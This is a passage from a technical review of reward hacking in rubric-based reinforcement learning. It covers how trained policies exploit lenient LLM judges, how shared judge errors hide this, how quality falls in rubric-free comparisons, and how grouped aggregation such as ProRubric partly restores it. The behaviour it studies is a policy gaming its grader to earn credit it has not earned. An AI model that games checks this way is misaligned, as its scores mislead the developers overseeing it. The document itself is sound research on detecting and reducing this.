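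The researchers also compared the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain. The strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had agreement scores of 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about as high as the panel members. The weak judge had 76.3 and 74.5. The experts' labels therefore support treating the panel as better than the weak judge, though by only three to seven points. They do not show that the panel is better than the strong judge, so when the panel rejects a credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, either could be right.

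### Counting the credit that is new and wrong

To separate real improvement from undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at credit the policy had gained since the last checkpoint, and asked how much of it the panel rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate and calculate it every 25 steps on 300 test prompts per domain:

1. The policy answers each prompt, and the training judge gives a verdict on every criterion.
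2. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge marks it met now but marked it missed at the previous checkpoint.
3. The three panel models grade the same answer. If all three reject a newly credited criterion, the credit counts as incorrect.
4. The total weight of the incorrect new credits, divided by the total weight of all new credits, is the exploitation rate.

In symbols,

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

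where the sums run over every criterion of every prompt, $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N_t$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited at checkpoint $t$, and $J_t$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it.

Here is an invented count for a single prompt, with a longer version of the chest-pain rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel models that credit it, step 125 |
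|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services | 4 | missed | met | 3 of 3 |
| Names two further warning signs | 3 | missed | met | 0 of 3 |
| Suggests a list of medicines | 2 | missed | met | 1 of 3 |
| Explains why waiting is dangerous | 3 | met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Asks about earlier heart problems | 1 | missed | missed | 0 of 3 |

Three criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 9. The panel unanimously rejects only one of them, the warning signs criterion, which has a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. The medicines criterion doesn't count as incorrect because one panel model accepted it. A majority rule would count it and raise the rate to 5/9, or 56%. The whole panel also rejects the explanation of why waiting is dangerous, but that criterion is excluded because the training judge had already credited it at step 100. The rate therefore measures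 what training is currently adding and largely misses mistakes that were there from the start.

### What the second grading found

Under the weak judge, the training score rose steeply in both domains, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. The exploitation rate showed no trend, ranging from 15% to 21% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in science.

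The exploitation rate starts at 39%, well above the 10.3% of medical criteria that the judge wrongly credited before training, because the two figures are shares of different sets of verdicts. The 10.3% is a share of all verdicts, including the many criteria that the judge correctly marked as missed. The exploitation rate covers only verdicts that have just changed from missed to met, and a larger share of those are mistakes.

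The larger policies earned higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates changed in almost the same way, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points. So the problem is not limited to the smallest policy.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The table shows these scores beside the panel's score for the weak-judge run.

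| Step | Panel score, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The paper reports that the weak-judge policy lost a quarter of its earlier gain after step 200, but the listed scores show a loss of about 19%. The paper also describes the strong-judge run as improving through the final checkpoint, though its scores level off after step 350.

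The decline of 0.015 is small. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% intervals of about ±0.02 for scores on a HealthBench subset of the same size. But every checkpoint answered the same prompts, which removes some of this noise, and the scores fall fairly steadily after step 200. The difference of 0.039 between the two final policies is more convincing than the decline.

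At step 450, the weak-judge policy was still well above its starting point on both measures. This run would not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires quality to fall below the starting level. The harm from using the weak judge was mainly that the policy missed improvement it could have made after step 200, and the training score did not show this.

### Three recurring mistakes

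Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 incorrect credits from the four main runs to find out why the weak and strong judges had given them. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted the sentences into three groups of similar size.

**Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things, and the judge marks it as met when the response supplies only some of them. One criterion required at least three distinct items, each with an explanation, but the judge accepted several relevant examples. Crediting one warning sign when the chest rubric asks for two is the same error. Judges made this mistake even though they were instructed to reject a criterion if any part was missing, except in lists introduced by phrases such as "for example".

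**Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The judge fills in content that the answer does not contain. In one case, the answer made a recommendation without the required explanation of why it was necessary, and the judge gave credit for the explanation anyway. In the chest example, a judge might read "don't wait" as an explanation of why waiting is dangerous.

**Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim required. For example, a judge would make this mistake if it accepted "see a doctor soon" when the rubric required "call emergency services now."

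The weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. So as training went on, the policies seem to have produced more answers that triggered the existing kinds of mistake rather than discovering new ones.

A weakness of this method is that GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so it was explaining disagreements that involved its own grades. It was also instructed to begin every explanation with "The verifier failed because it", which presupposes that the training judge was wrong.

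Models as strong as the panel judges make similar mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 checked whether a programmer had merged similar tests into parameterized ones. It credited the criterion because some tests were parameterized, even though repetitive tests remained. In another case, a criterion required that all the information in a report date from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the report's stated time frame and missed older evidence in the text.

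### Similar curves in other runs

*Rubric Dropout* also graded its runs with two judges. It tests a remedy that randomly removes criteria from the reward, but this section covers only the ordinary runs it includes for comparison. The study trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to prompts from outside the training data. The medical models answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts, and the science models answered 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions.

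In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the reference score peaked near step 240 while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, the reference score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

The study also reports the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the reference judge rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate, it includes old mistakes as well as new ones and can be computed from a single checkpoint. If the reference judge in the worked count above is one of the panel models that rejected the medicines criterion, the training judge overclaims three of the five criteria, or 60%.

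| Run without dropout | Highest reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 | Average overclaim, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 47.1% |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 57.6% |
| Science, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 46.7% |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 48.3% |

When the two judges disagreed, the training judge was almost always the more lenient one. At step 600 of the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the training judge credited 41.5% of criteria that the reference judge rejected, and rejected only 2.5% that the reference judge credited. In science the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%.

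These runs are a useful check on Mahmoud and colleagues' results because they used different policies, a different reference judge and test rubrics kept out of training. They are not fully independent, since the two studies share an author, a company, the RubricHub data and the weak training judge.

Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found the same pattern with other judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, which also served as the reference judge. Each judge gave an answer a single score from 0 to 9. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually received the maximum score from them while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a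 rubric for each prompt raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7, but the policies still hacked it.

### What a constant judge error can imitate

*Rubric Dropout* relies on the direction of the two judges' curves rather than the size of the gap between them, because the gap could be large simply because one judge is lenient. A constant bias would raise or lower a judge's whole curve, but it could not make one curve fall while the other rises.

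A little algebra extends this argument to errors that occur at a constant rate. Let $p$ be the share of criteria that the answers really meet. Suppose a judge credits a share $a$ of the unmet criteria and misses a share $b$ of the met ones. Its score is then

$$(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

If the judge is better than chance, $a + b$ is less than 1, so the score rises and falls with $p$. Two such judges with constant error rates can therefore give different scores, but their scores will rise and fall together. This assumes that each judge's error rates are similar across criteria. Otherwise, the scores could diverge because the policy was improving on some criteria and getting worse on others.

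When the curves move apart, the error rate of at least one judge has probably changed. This can happen even if the judge itself stays the same, because the answers it grades are changing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats bias as a function of the answer. For example, a judge with a constant preference for long answers becomes more biased as the answers get longer. *Checking the Checkers* reports a large shift of this kind outside rubric training. A verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger generator's. Agreement rates measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to a judge's accuracy later in the run.

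The same reasoning applies to the reference judge. If it consistently scores long or heavily formatted answers too low, its score could fall without any real loss of quality. Answers became 4.1 times as long in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run and 2.8 times as long in the strong-judge one. Late in the *Rubric Dropout* science run, every answer from the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the length limit, so part of the fall in its reference score may come from answers being cut off. Cut-off answers are a real loss of quality, but a cruder failure than answers that only appear to meet the criteria. The training judge is still more likely to be the source of the divergence in these studies, because training rewards answers that trigger its errors and never uses the reference judge's verdicts.

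The exploitation rate is easier to misread than the two curves, because it can rise even if the judge's error rate doesn't change. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 10% of unmet criteria, and 100 criteria had no credit at the last checkpoint. If the policy has since learned to meet 20 of them, the judge credits those 20 and about 8 of the other 80, so 29% of the new credit is wrong. Later in training, the policy might learn to meet only 4 out of 100 uncredited criteria between checkpoints. The judge would then credit those 4 and about 10 of the other 96, so 71% of the new credit would be wrong.

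Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) document a related effect in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. They tested whether a checker of answer format scored fully successful answers to school mathematics problems above failures. After the policy was trained, the checker's result on this test fell from 0.92 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, though it still recognized badly formatted answers almost perfectly. The policy had learned the format, so 96% of the remaining failures were well formatted, up from 16%, and the checker could no longer tell them from successes.

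A rising exploitation rate therefore shows that a growing share of recent gains is false, but it doesn't show that the policy is getting better at triggering the judge's errors. The two score curves are stronger evidence of that, because if the judge's error rates had stayed constant, the training score would have levelled off when the panel's score did.

### Errors the judges share

A second grading finds only the mistakes on which it disagrees with the first. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because they count a credit as incorrect only when all three judges on the panel reject it. This is right if the panel tends to be too lenient, but the rates could be too high if all three judges are too strict in the same way.

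Both kinds of shared error seem likely. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is that correlation. For the nine judges this gives 2.2 votes, and for a panel of three with the same correlation it would give about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

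*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the most confident mistakes that one judge, a classifier-like model called Jev, made on rubric criteria, including some from HealthBench. Three language models repeated 96.0% of those verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated them too. On six of seven datasets with graded scales, every judge in this comparison also rated the texts lower on average than people did. Shared strictness of this kind could inflate an exploitation rate.

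Judges from the same company may share even more errors. In a study of product labelling, *SynthAVE* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Mahmoud and colleagues' two training judges and GPT-5.4 all come from OpenAI. If GPT-5.4 repeats a training judge's mistake, the panel's rejection is no longer unanimous, and the mistake isn't counted.

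Adding a third judge may not expose the problem. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, answers that fooled both the training judge and the reference judge also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for a separate benchmark. The researchers discovered this only by reading the answers.

### How far the results generalize

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once, so their error bars reflect the choice of test prompts, not the randomness of training. *Rubric Dropout* also has one run for each ordinary configuration, but it ran one dropout setting twice and got late reference scores of 23.1% and 26.2%. That three-point difference is about as large as the decline in the 8-billion-parameter medical run, though far smaller than the decline in science.

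The advantage of a strong training judge may also depend on the setup. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with five different judges. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini scored highest on HealthBench, at 0.339, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored a middling 0.322. GPT-4o-mini was also the grader, which could have favoured the policy trained with it, but the ranking stayed similar when a model from another family regraded the answers. The training judges gave one overall score per answer, so accuracy on individual criteria may have mattered less. In *QUBRIC* (2026), three training judges of very different sizes produced policies of comparable quality. Neither result contradicts the widening gap that Mahmoud and colleagues measured, but a judge's general capability evidently does not determine how good the policy will be.

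All these policies have at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the reference judges are far more capable. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) notes that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy over-optimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. This fits the similar exploitation rates at three sizes. But a developer training a frontier model may have no judge clearly stronger than the policy, and these studies do not test that case.

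### What periodic second grading costs

Second grading is practical because it needs only a small sample. Each medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues produced about a million training answers (12,519 prompts, 16 answers each, five passes). Grading 300 answers at each of 20 checkpoints would cover 6,000 answers. A panel of three judges would need 18,000 calls to do this, if each call covered a whole rubric, as in their study.

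*Rubric Dropout* lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. If one grading call reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,000, grading a million training answers would cost about $1,050 with GPT-4o-mini and $24,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Grading only the 6,000 checkpoint answers would cost about $144 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about $430 with a panel of three models at similar prices. The estimate leaves out the computing time needed to generate the test answers.

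Cheaper judges would reduce the cost further. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $2 to $20 for roughly 5,000 separate verdicts from lower-priced language models, and about six cents for the same verdicts from Jev. But these judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them would lower the chance of missing a failure by less than their number suggests.

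## Comparing answers without the rubric

Regrading a run with the same rubric can't reveal faults the rubric doesn't cover. If an answer to the chest-pain question meets every criterion but adds three paragraphs on home remedies, one of them dangerous, even a perfect judge will give it full marks.

### The preference reverses

To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues also had judges compare answers without the rubric. They used the medical run with the strong training judge, in which the training score and the panel's score had stayed close together, and compared the final policy's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel judges preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

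There were 432 prompts without ties. On 304 of them (70%), a majority of the panel chose the trained model's answer when judging with the rubric and the untrained model's answer when judging without it. The reverse happened on only 8 prompts.

In the rubric-free comparison, the judges saw each pair in both orders and scored both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities. They then gave an overall score, which did not have to be the average.

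| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy improved only on completeness, the quality a checklist measures most directly. Each of the three panel models preferred the untrained model's answers on 68% to 73% of prompts.

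Training with a strong judge reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even the science policy trained with the strong judge, which came closest to matching its starting model, won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

The strong-judge policy's gain on HealthBench does not independently confirm that its answers improved. When the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model in 57% of the 718 pairs without ties. HealthBench is itself a checklist, so a policy that has learned to cover more points can score higher on it without giving better answers.

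### What to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from what the criteria reward. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria in the rubrics for 500 prompts as presence-based or absence-based. A presence-based criterion gives credit for something the answer contains, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, while an absence-based criterion gives credit for avoiding a fault. The sign of the weight does not distinguish the two, because all the weights in this dataset are positive, including those on absence-based criteria such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

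Presence-based criteria are easier to write. An author who knows the case can list the facts a good answer should contain, but an answer can go wrong in too many ways to list. It might misstate a dose, sound too certain, drift off the subject or bury the urgent advice. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many of these errors, but the judge must check every claim instead of looking for one fact.

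| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
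| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither type. Safety disclaimers improved most, probably because one stock sentence about consulting a doctor suits almost any medical prompt. Specific facts, which require knowledge, improved much less.

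With these weights, absence-based criteria could hardly have restrained the policy. The total rubric score rose by 13.5 points, nearly all of it from presence-based criteria. If the policy had failed every absence-based criterion by the end of training, it would have lost about 4.4 points and still finished about 9 points above its starting score.

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. The rubric-free reversal was weaker on HealthBench. But the policy never trained on those rubrics, so the weaker reversal doesn't show that a more balanced rubric would have prevented the loss.

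### More claims, and more wrong ones

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted the factual claims in the answers and how many were wrong, and both counts rose. Claim counts help show whether a policy's answers have become less accurate or just contain more claims.

The researchers compared answers to the same prompt from eight checkpoints. Pooling all the prompts would have been misleading, because difficult prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors. When an answer met more presence-based criteria than was usual for its prompt, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more wrong claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria the answer met (−0.01). The number of absence-based criteria met was unrelated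 to length or the number of claims.

Suppose an answer with 10 claims, one of them wrong, grows to 30 claims, three of them wrong. The error rate is still 10%, but the reader has 20 more claims to get through, two of them false. The longer answer could easily be worse for a patient who may act on any of the claims.

This evidence is correlational, because the study did not vary the mix of criteria or hold length constant. Comparing each prompt with itself removes differences between prompts, but any two quantities that both rise during training will still be correlated. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes instead that the reversal comes mainly from how the reward adds up the verdicts.

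### Bias in the rubric-free judges

The judges had no rubric, but their instructions still favoured short answers. Mahmoud and colleagues made conciseness one of the five qualities in the prompt and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The correctness score was 5 for one or two wrong claims, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. The longer answer in the example above would therefore drop from 5 to 3 even though its error rate had not changed.

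So the reversal partly reflects the researchers' view of what makes a good answer. That view is reasonable for medical advice, but someone who wants thorough coverage could choose a different standard. Language-model judges also tend to favour long answers by default, so the instructions may have corrected that bias or introduced the opposite one, and the experiment can't show which.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with a different policy, Qwen3-4B, and two other judges, which also had instructions to consider unnecessary verbosity. The judges compared about 300 pairs of answers per domain in both orders, and the researchers excluded ties and pairs where the order changed the decision. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, averaged over three training runs.

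| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The medical reversal held up, but the two judges gave almost opposite verdicts on the same science answers. A team that used only one judge would have seen a clear result and had no reason to doubt it. On writing tasks, both judges nearly always preferred the trained policy, so they don't simply penalize answers from rubric-trained models.

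The same study tested length more directly by retraining the medical policy with half the response limit. Its answers became 42% shorter, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training hardly changed, rising from 26.0 to 27.1. The untrained model scored 54.1, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the loss. However, the original trained answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so the shortened ones were still more than twice as long.

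Physicians, like model judges, sometimes object to length. One of their criteria, for a question about a baby with a fever, requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded these criteria, and its agreement with physicians (0.62) was close to the physicians' agreement with one another (0.65). That agreement supports its verdicts on single criteria, but not its overall preferences between answers.

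### Judges that prefer models to experts

Rubric-free judges can also favour machine-written prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) describes an experiment that Meta first announced in September 2026. The researchers removed one section from good computer science papers and asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 to write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then compared the replacements with the originals, without a rubric and in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had generated for the section, the replacement scored higher every time.

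Length can't explain this preference, because the sections were similar in length. Calling it a bias assumes the experts' sections were better, which the study did not check with a blind human comparison. If judges favour fluent, wide-ranging text in general, the bias would have helped the trained policy in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, so it can't explain why the untrained model won. But a model judge with this bias could miss a decline that an expert would notice.

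The standard rubrics had the same weakness as the medical ones. They listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section scored higher if it summarized the whole paper, and human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

Li and colleagues tried to correct this by using expert writing as outside information. A model repeatedly revised the instructions for generating rubrics so that the human-written section of a paper would score higher than a model-written one. They used eight papers for the revisions and held back five for testing. On the five held-back papers, the human sections scored 4.2 points lower than the model's before the revisions and up to 2.76 points higher afterward. The new rubrics rewarded selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

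The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B on these rubrics, built a second set to expose the model's remaining weaknesses, and trained it again. They used a third set only for evaluation. On the scale below, the human originals score 10.

| Policy | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

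After the first round, the policy outscored the human originals on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the second set had fallen by a third. The team built the second set to find this policy's faults, which partly explains the low score. But the untrained model had scored 10.4 on the same rubrics, so the faults seem to have come from training, even though the training rubrics had been aligned with expert writing.

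In a related experiment on story writing, the learned rubric missed that the policy's sentences were getting too long. The policy's rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 while its average sentence grew from 13.4 to 27.1 words, compared with 17.1 for the human authors. When the researchers multiplied the reward by a computed measure of similarity to human text, the average sentence length fell to 19.7 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. Checks like this take almost no compute and don't need a judge, but they only catch problems in features that someone thought to measure.

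### What human graders preferred

There is little human evidence on the reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues had experts grade individual criteria but reported no human comparisons of whole answers from the trained and untrained models.

In blind comparisons in Meta's study, people preferred the policy trained on the expert-aligned rubrics to the untrained one, by 16 to 2 for paper sections and 19 to 1 for stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out that these are only 38 judgments, 18 of them by researchers rating sections of their own papers. The team behind the study also made the story judgments. They criticized the untrained model for turning sections into miniature papers and including unnecessary detail, which supports the idea that experts value selection over coverage. But they did not compare the model's sections with the human originals or test a policy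 trained on ordinary rubrics.

Another human comparison favoured ordinary rubric training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an annotator preferred the trained policy's answers on 72 of 100 science questions and the untrained model's on 6, with 22 ties or unsure cases. However, the annotator saw a reference answer and the titles of the rubric's criteria, which could have drawn attention to coverage. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, had not been tuned to follow instructions, so it was probably easier to improve than the one Mahmoud and colleagues used.

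Human and model judges sometimes agree when they compare answers without a rubric. *RARE* (2026) compared video scripts from two policies, one trained with a fixed rubric and the other with a rubric that changed during training. Five doctoral students preferred the changing-rubric policy's scripts in 38 of 60 pairs and the fixed-rubric policy's in 13. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 also favoured the changing-rubric policy in a larger comparison. Since both policies were trained with rubrics, these comparisons don't show whether either was better than the untrained model.

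Comparing answers without the rubric is cheap enough to repeat during a run. A panel of three models judging 500 pairs in both orders needs 3,000 calls. If each call reads 2,500 tokens and writes 700, evaluating a checkpoint would cost about $54 at Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices. Asking clinicians to compare 100 of the same pairs, also without the rubric, would estimate their preference with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether they share the panel's strong preference for the untrained model.

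## Experiments on weights and on how verdicts are added up

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to what their rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum of the verdicts. Researchers can test the second explanation by keeping every criterion and changing only how the verdicts are combined. In medicine, this change recovers about a third of the loss.

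### What one criterion pays

In the chest-pain example, answer C outscores answer B by 0.6 to 0.5 even though it leaves out the instruction to call emergency services. This is called compensation, and it happens because, under a sum, meeting enough easy criteria makes up for missing an essential one.

The formula shows how strong the incentive is. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an answer earns the credit for criterion $i$, either by meeting it or by avoiding the fault it names, and let $W$ be the total absolute weight. The expected reward is then a weighted average of these probabilities, and the payoff for raising one of them is

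$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{|w_i|}{W}$$

This rate doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is or what else the answer contains. Making the call ten percentage points more likely adds 0.04 to the expected reward, and the same increase for the warning signs adds 0.03. If the policy learns to list signs three times as fast as it learns to recognize an emergency, the reward from listing signs grows more than twice as fast.

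Now suppose that some criteria form a group with combined weight $W_I$, and that an answer earns this weight only if it gets the credit for all of them. If the criteria succeed or fail independently, the payoff becomes

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_I}{W}\prod_{j \in I,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Meeting a criterion now raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability that the answer also meets the other criteria in its group. For example, suppose a policy names the warning signs in 90% of its answers but recommends the call in only 10%, and these two criteria are in one group with a weight of 7.

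| Change in the policy | Gain under the sum | Gain under the group rule |
|---|---|---|
| Names the signs 10 points more often | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| Recommends the call 10 points more often | 0.040 | 0.063 |

The group rule makes the call about nine times as valuable as the signs. Treating the two as independent is a simplification, since an answer that presents the symptoms as serious is likely to include both.

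However, grouping does not guarantee a sensible ranking, because the result depends on which criteria someone chooses to group. With this group, B earns 0.1 and C earns 0.3, because B leaves out the signs and so loses the credit for its call. If the call is grouped with the driving criterion instead, and the signs with the medicines, B and C tie at 0.5.

### Same criteria, different aggregation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scores medical policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage, which most papers report, is the score on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on. Neither set was used in training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the grading for both.

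The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the ordinary weighted sum three times, for 300 steps each. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In one of the trained policy's answers, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

They then sorted each medical rubric into two to five groups based on phases of care, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. One variant kept the criteria word for word and told the judge that all criteria in a group must hold. In the full method, ProRubric, a language model rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the whole group. Group scores are still added together, so ProRubric reduces compensation but does not eliminate it.

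| What changed | Reward or training method | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| – | Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Aggregation | Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Aggregation | One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Aggregation and wording | ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Aggregation and wording | ProRubric, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
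| Aggregation and wording | ProRubric, partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Aggregation and wording | ProRubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Length | Sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Drift penalty | Sum, KL coefficient 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Drift penalty | Sum, KL coefficient 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Weights | Sum, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Aggregation, wording and drift penalty | ProRubric, KL coefficient 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
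| Aggregation, wording and drift penalty | ProRubric, KL coefficient 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 |
| Data without a reward | Imitation of good answers | 66.3 | 35.1 |

The medical runs in the table have three seeds each. The imitation scores come from slightly different sets of prompts.

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the summed reward, and using a single overall score recovered 10.7. No reinforcement-learning variant matched the untrained model's appropriateness. ProRubric with the strong KL penalty came within half a point, but that policy had changed little, with answers averaging 3,300 characters compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

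With the strong KL penalty, the sum still kept about a third of its coverage gain, so the researchers' conclusion that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping learning is slightly too strong. ProRubric offers a better trade-off. With the weaker penalty, it reached almost the same appropriateness as the sum did with the strong one, and two points more coverage. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 5 points of appropriateness under the strong penalty, but it led by 4.3.

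Imitation raised appropriateness well above the starting level, although each answer in the dataset had been chosen as the best of six by rubric score. The prompts and rubrics therefore don't cause the loss on their own. But imitation removes the reward and also changes the learning method and the source of the answers, so this comparison can't show which difference prevented the loss.

To test for weight misspecification, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria (13.5% of the total), removed formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness did not improve. If all the criteria started with equal weights, these changes raised the critical ones from 13.5% to about 38% of the positive weight, so the policy could still earn many points from easier criteria. Moderate reweighting is therefore not enough, but more extreme reweighting might do better.

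### What the grouped rewards have in common

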